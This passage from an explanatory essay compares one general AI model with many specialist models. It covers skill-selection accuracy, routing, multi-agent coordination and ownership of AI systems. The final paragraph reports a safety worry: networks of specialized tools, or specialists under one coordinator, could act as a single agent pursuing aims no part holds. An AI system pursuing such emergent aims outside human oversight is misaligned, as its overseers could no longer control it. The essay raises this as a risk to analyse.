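where $n$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls. The last term subtracts a penalty for similarity between skills, with $I$ measuring the similarity and $\epsilon$ the model's sensitivity to it. The first term alone fitted the results closely, with $\kappa$ at 91.8 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 83.5 for GPT-4o.

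The fitted curve declines more gradually than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical size and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o-mini, the curve gives about 90 percent accuracy with 20 skills, 72 percent with 50, 45 percent with 100 and 20 percent with 200. The threshold is the point where accuracy has fallen by half, well after the decline begins. The stronger model had the lower threshold in this experiment, although Li says stronger models have higher ones.

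The similarity of the skills mattered at least as much as their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose the right one. When Li replaced half of them with near-duplicates of the rest, such as averaging a list alongside summing it, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With large libraries, choosing first a group of related skills and then one skill in the group raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to 83–85 percent, and GPT-4o's from about 63 to 72 percent.

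#### Newer models

Both models in Li's study are old, and newer ones handle much larger libraries when they only have to choose a skill. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three open-weight models 82 practical tasks and added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the useful ones. The models opened 74 percent of the skills they needed when there were no extra skills, but 27 percent when there were 1,000, and in about half of those runs they opened none. When the same models only had to choose from the full list, they still picked 74 percent of the right skills. For a library of that size, Li's fitted curve predicts an accuracy below 2 percent. The tests differ, since Liu and colleagues allowed up to five choices and their extra skills did not duplicate the useful ones, but the gap is too large for Li's threshold to be a general limit.

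A separate call to the same model fixed this by choosing up to five skills before work began, and the model doing the task saw only those. With 1,000 extra skills, this raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 38.6 to 51.6 percent, the same as with no extra skills. It also reduced the text the models had to read by almost three quarters.

Other tests support this reading. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that accuracy dropped when a library grew from one skill to ten but changed little from ten to thirty. In *SkillsVote* (2026), GPT-5.5 searched a library of 79,141 skills and ranked a correct one first for 71 percent of queries, compared with 52 percent for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. In *The Router Within*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the internal values of an unchanged 32-billion-parameter model to choose skills. They added only 7.9 million trained parameters,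 0.025 percent of the model's size, and outperformed systems that used separate models to choose. Their method also became more accurate with a better underlying model, so wrong choices may well become less common as general models improve.

#### Separate systems also need someone to choose

Even if the skills are split among a hundred systems, someone still has to choose which system gets each job. Suppose a specialist scores 95 on its own task and 20 on any other, while a general model scores 85 on everything. If the chooser is right three times in four and otherwise sends the job to the wrong specialist, the average score is about 76, which is worse than the general model's. The specialists do better only if the chooser is right at least 87 percent of the time. But suppose the chooser's only mistake is to pick no specialist when one would have suited the job, and the general model does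 the job instead. Then being right three times in four gives an average of 92.5. In practice, most mistakes do seem to be of this kind. In both *Skill-Use* and the experiments by Liu and colleagues, models failed to use any skill far more often than they used a wrong one.

Separate agents also have to exchange information. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, with equal computation. The best team arrangement performed 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, because the work divided into independent parts. The worst performed 70 percent worse on a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent could already solve more than about 45 percent of the problems. This figure is only a rough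 guide, since the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. The agents were general-purpose models, so the study doesn't measure what trained specialists would add.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that coordination overhead does not grow in proportion to the number of agents, and that a fixed structure helps control it. This is partly because of the number of possible connections. A hundred agents that can all talk to each other form 4,950 pairs. If they all report to one coordinating agent instead, there are only a hundred links, but that agent is in charge of the rest.

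### One owner or a hundred

A single developer could own the same hundred specialists and the general model, or it could own only the general model while a hundred firms own one specialist each.

| | One developer owns all the specialists | A hundred firms own one each |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's score on its own task | 95 | 95 |
| General model's score on that task | 85 | 85 |
| Specialists that one owner can withdraw or change | 100 | 1 |
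| Owners who must agree before all the specialists serve one plan | 1 | 100 |

The argument from limited capacity concerns only how well specialists perform. A developer could sell each specialist to a different firm without changing any parameters. The sale would change who sets prices, who sees users' data and who can refuse a request, but not how well any specialist predicts protein structures or reads scans. So even if specialists do perform better, that doesn't determine how power is distributed.

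Counting owners can also mislead. If the hundred firms all tuned copies of a base model rented from one developer, the developer could raise their costs or cut them all off at once. If most customers reached the firms through the developer's general model, the developer could decide which firms got work. Conversely, one general model can serve many independent actors. The two sides in a lawsuit might use identical copies with opposite instructions. A developer that publishes its model's parameters also gives up much of its control over who uses them.

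Li's analysis of which teams of agents can be converted into a single agent gives some reasons to keep AI systems separate. The conversion fails if the agents hold private information, have opposing aims, need to work independently or use different underlying models. A bank won't show its records to a rival's system, and a negotiator shouldn't share a memory with the other side. These obstacles would remain even if memory and computation were unlimited.

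Ownership also depends on the cost of dealing with outsiders. Suppose a specialist's better answer is worth $5 to a company, and that finding, paying and checking an outside supplier costs $8 each time. The company will do without the specialist or build its own. If the cost falls to $1, it will buy from outside, even though the specialist is no better. Tomašev and colleagues expect these costs to fall with standard protocols that let agents find and call one another. They warn that if the costs fall almost to zero, networks of agents could grow faster than the safeguards for them.

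Owners may not keep their systems narrow. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a worry, raised by Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern, that competing organizations will have strong incentives to give specialized tools more general abilities because broader tools are more useful. The review adds that a system of specialized tools could behave as an agent even if none of its parts does. Tomašev and colleagues compare such systems to corporations, which can pursue aims that no single employee has. A hundred specialists under one coordinator could therefore amount to one powerful actor, even if a different firm built each of them.
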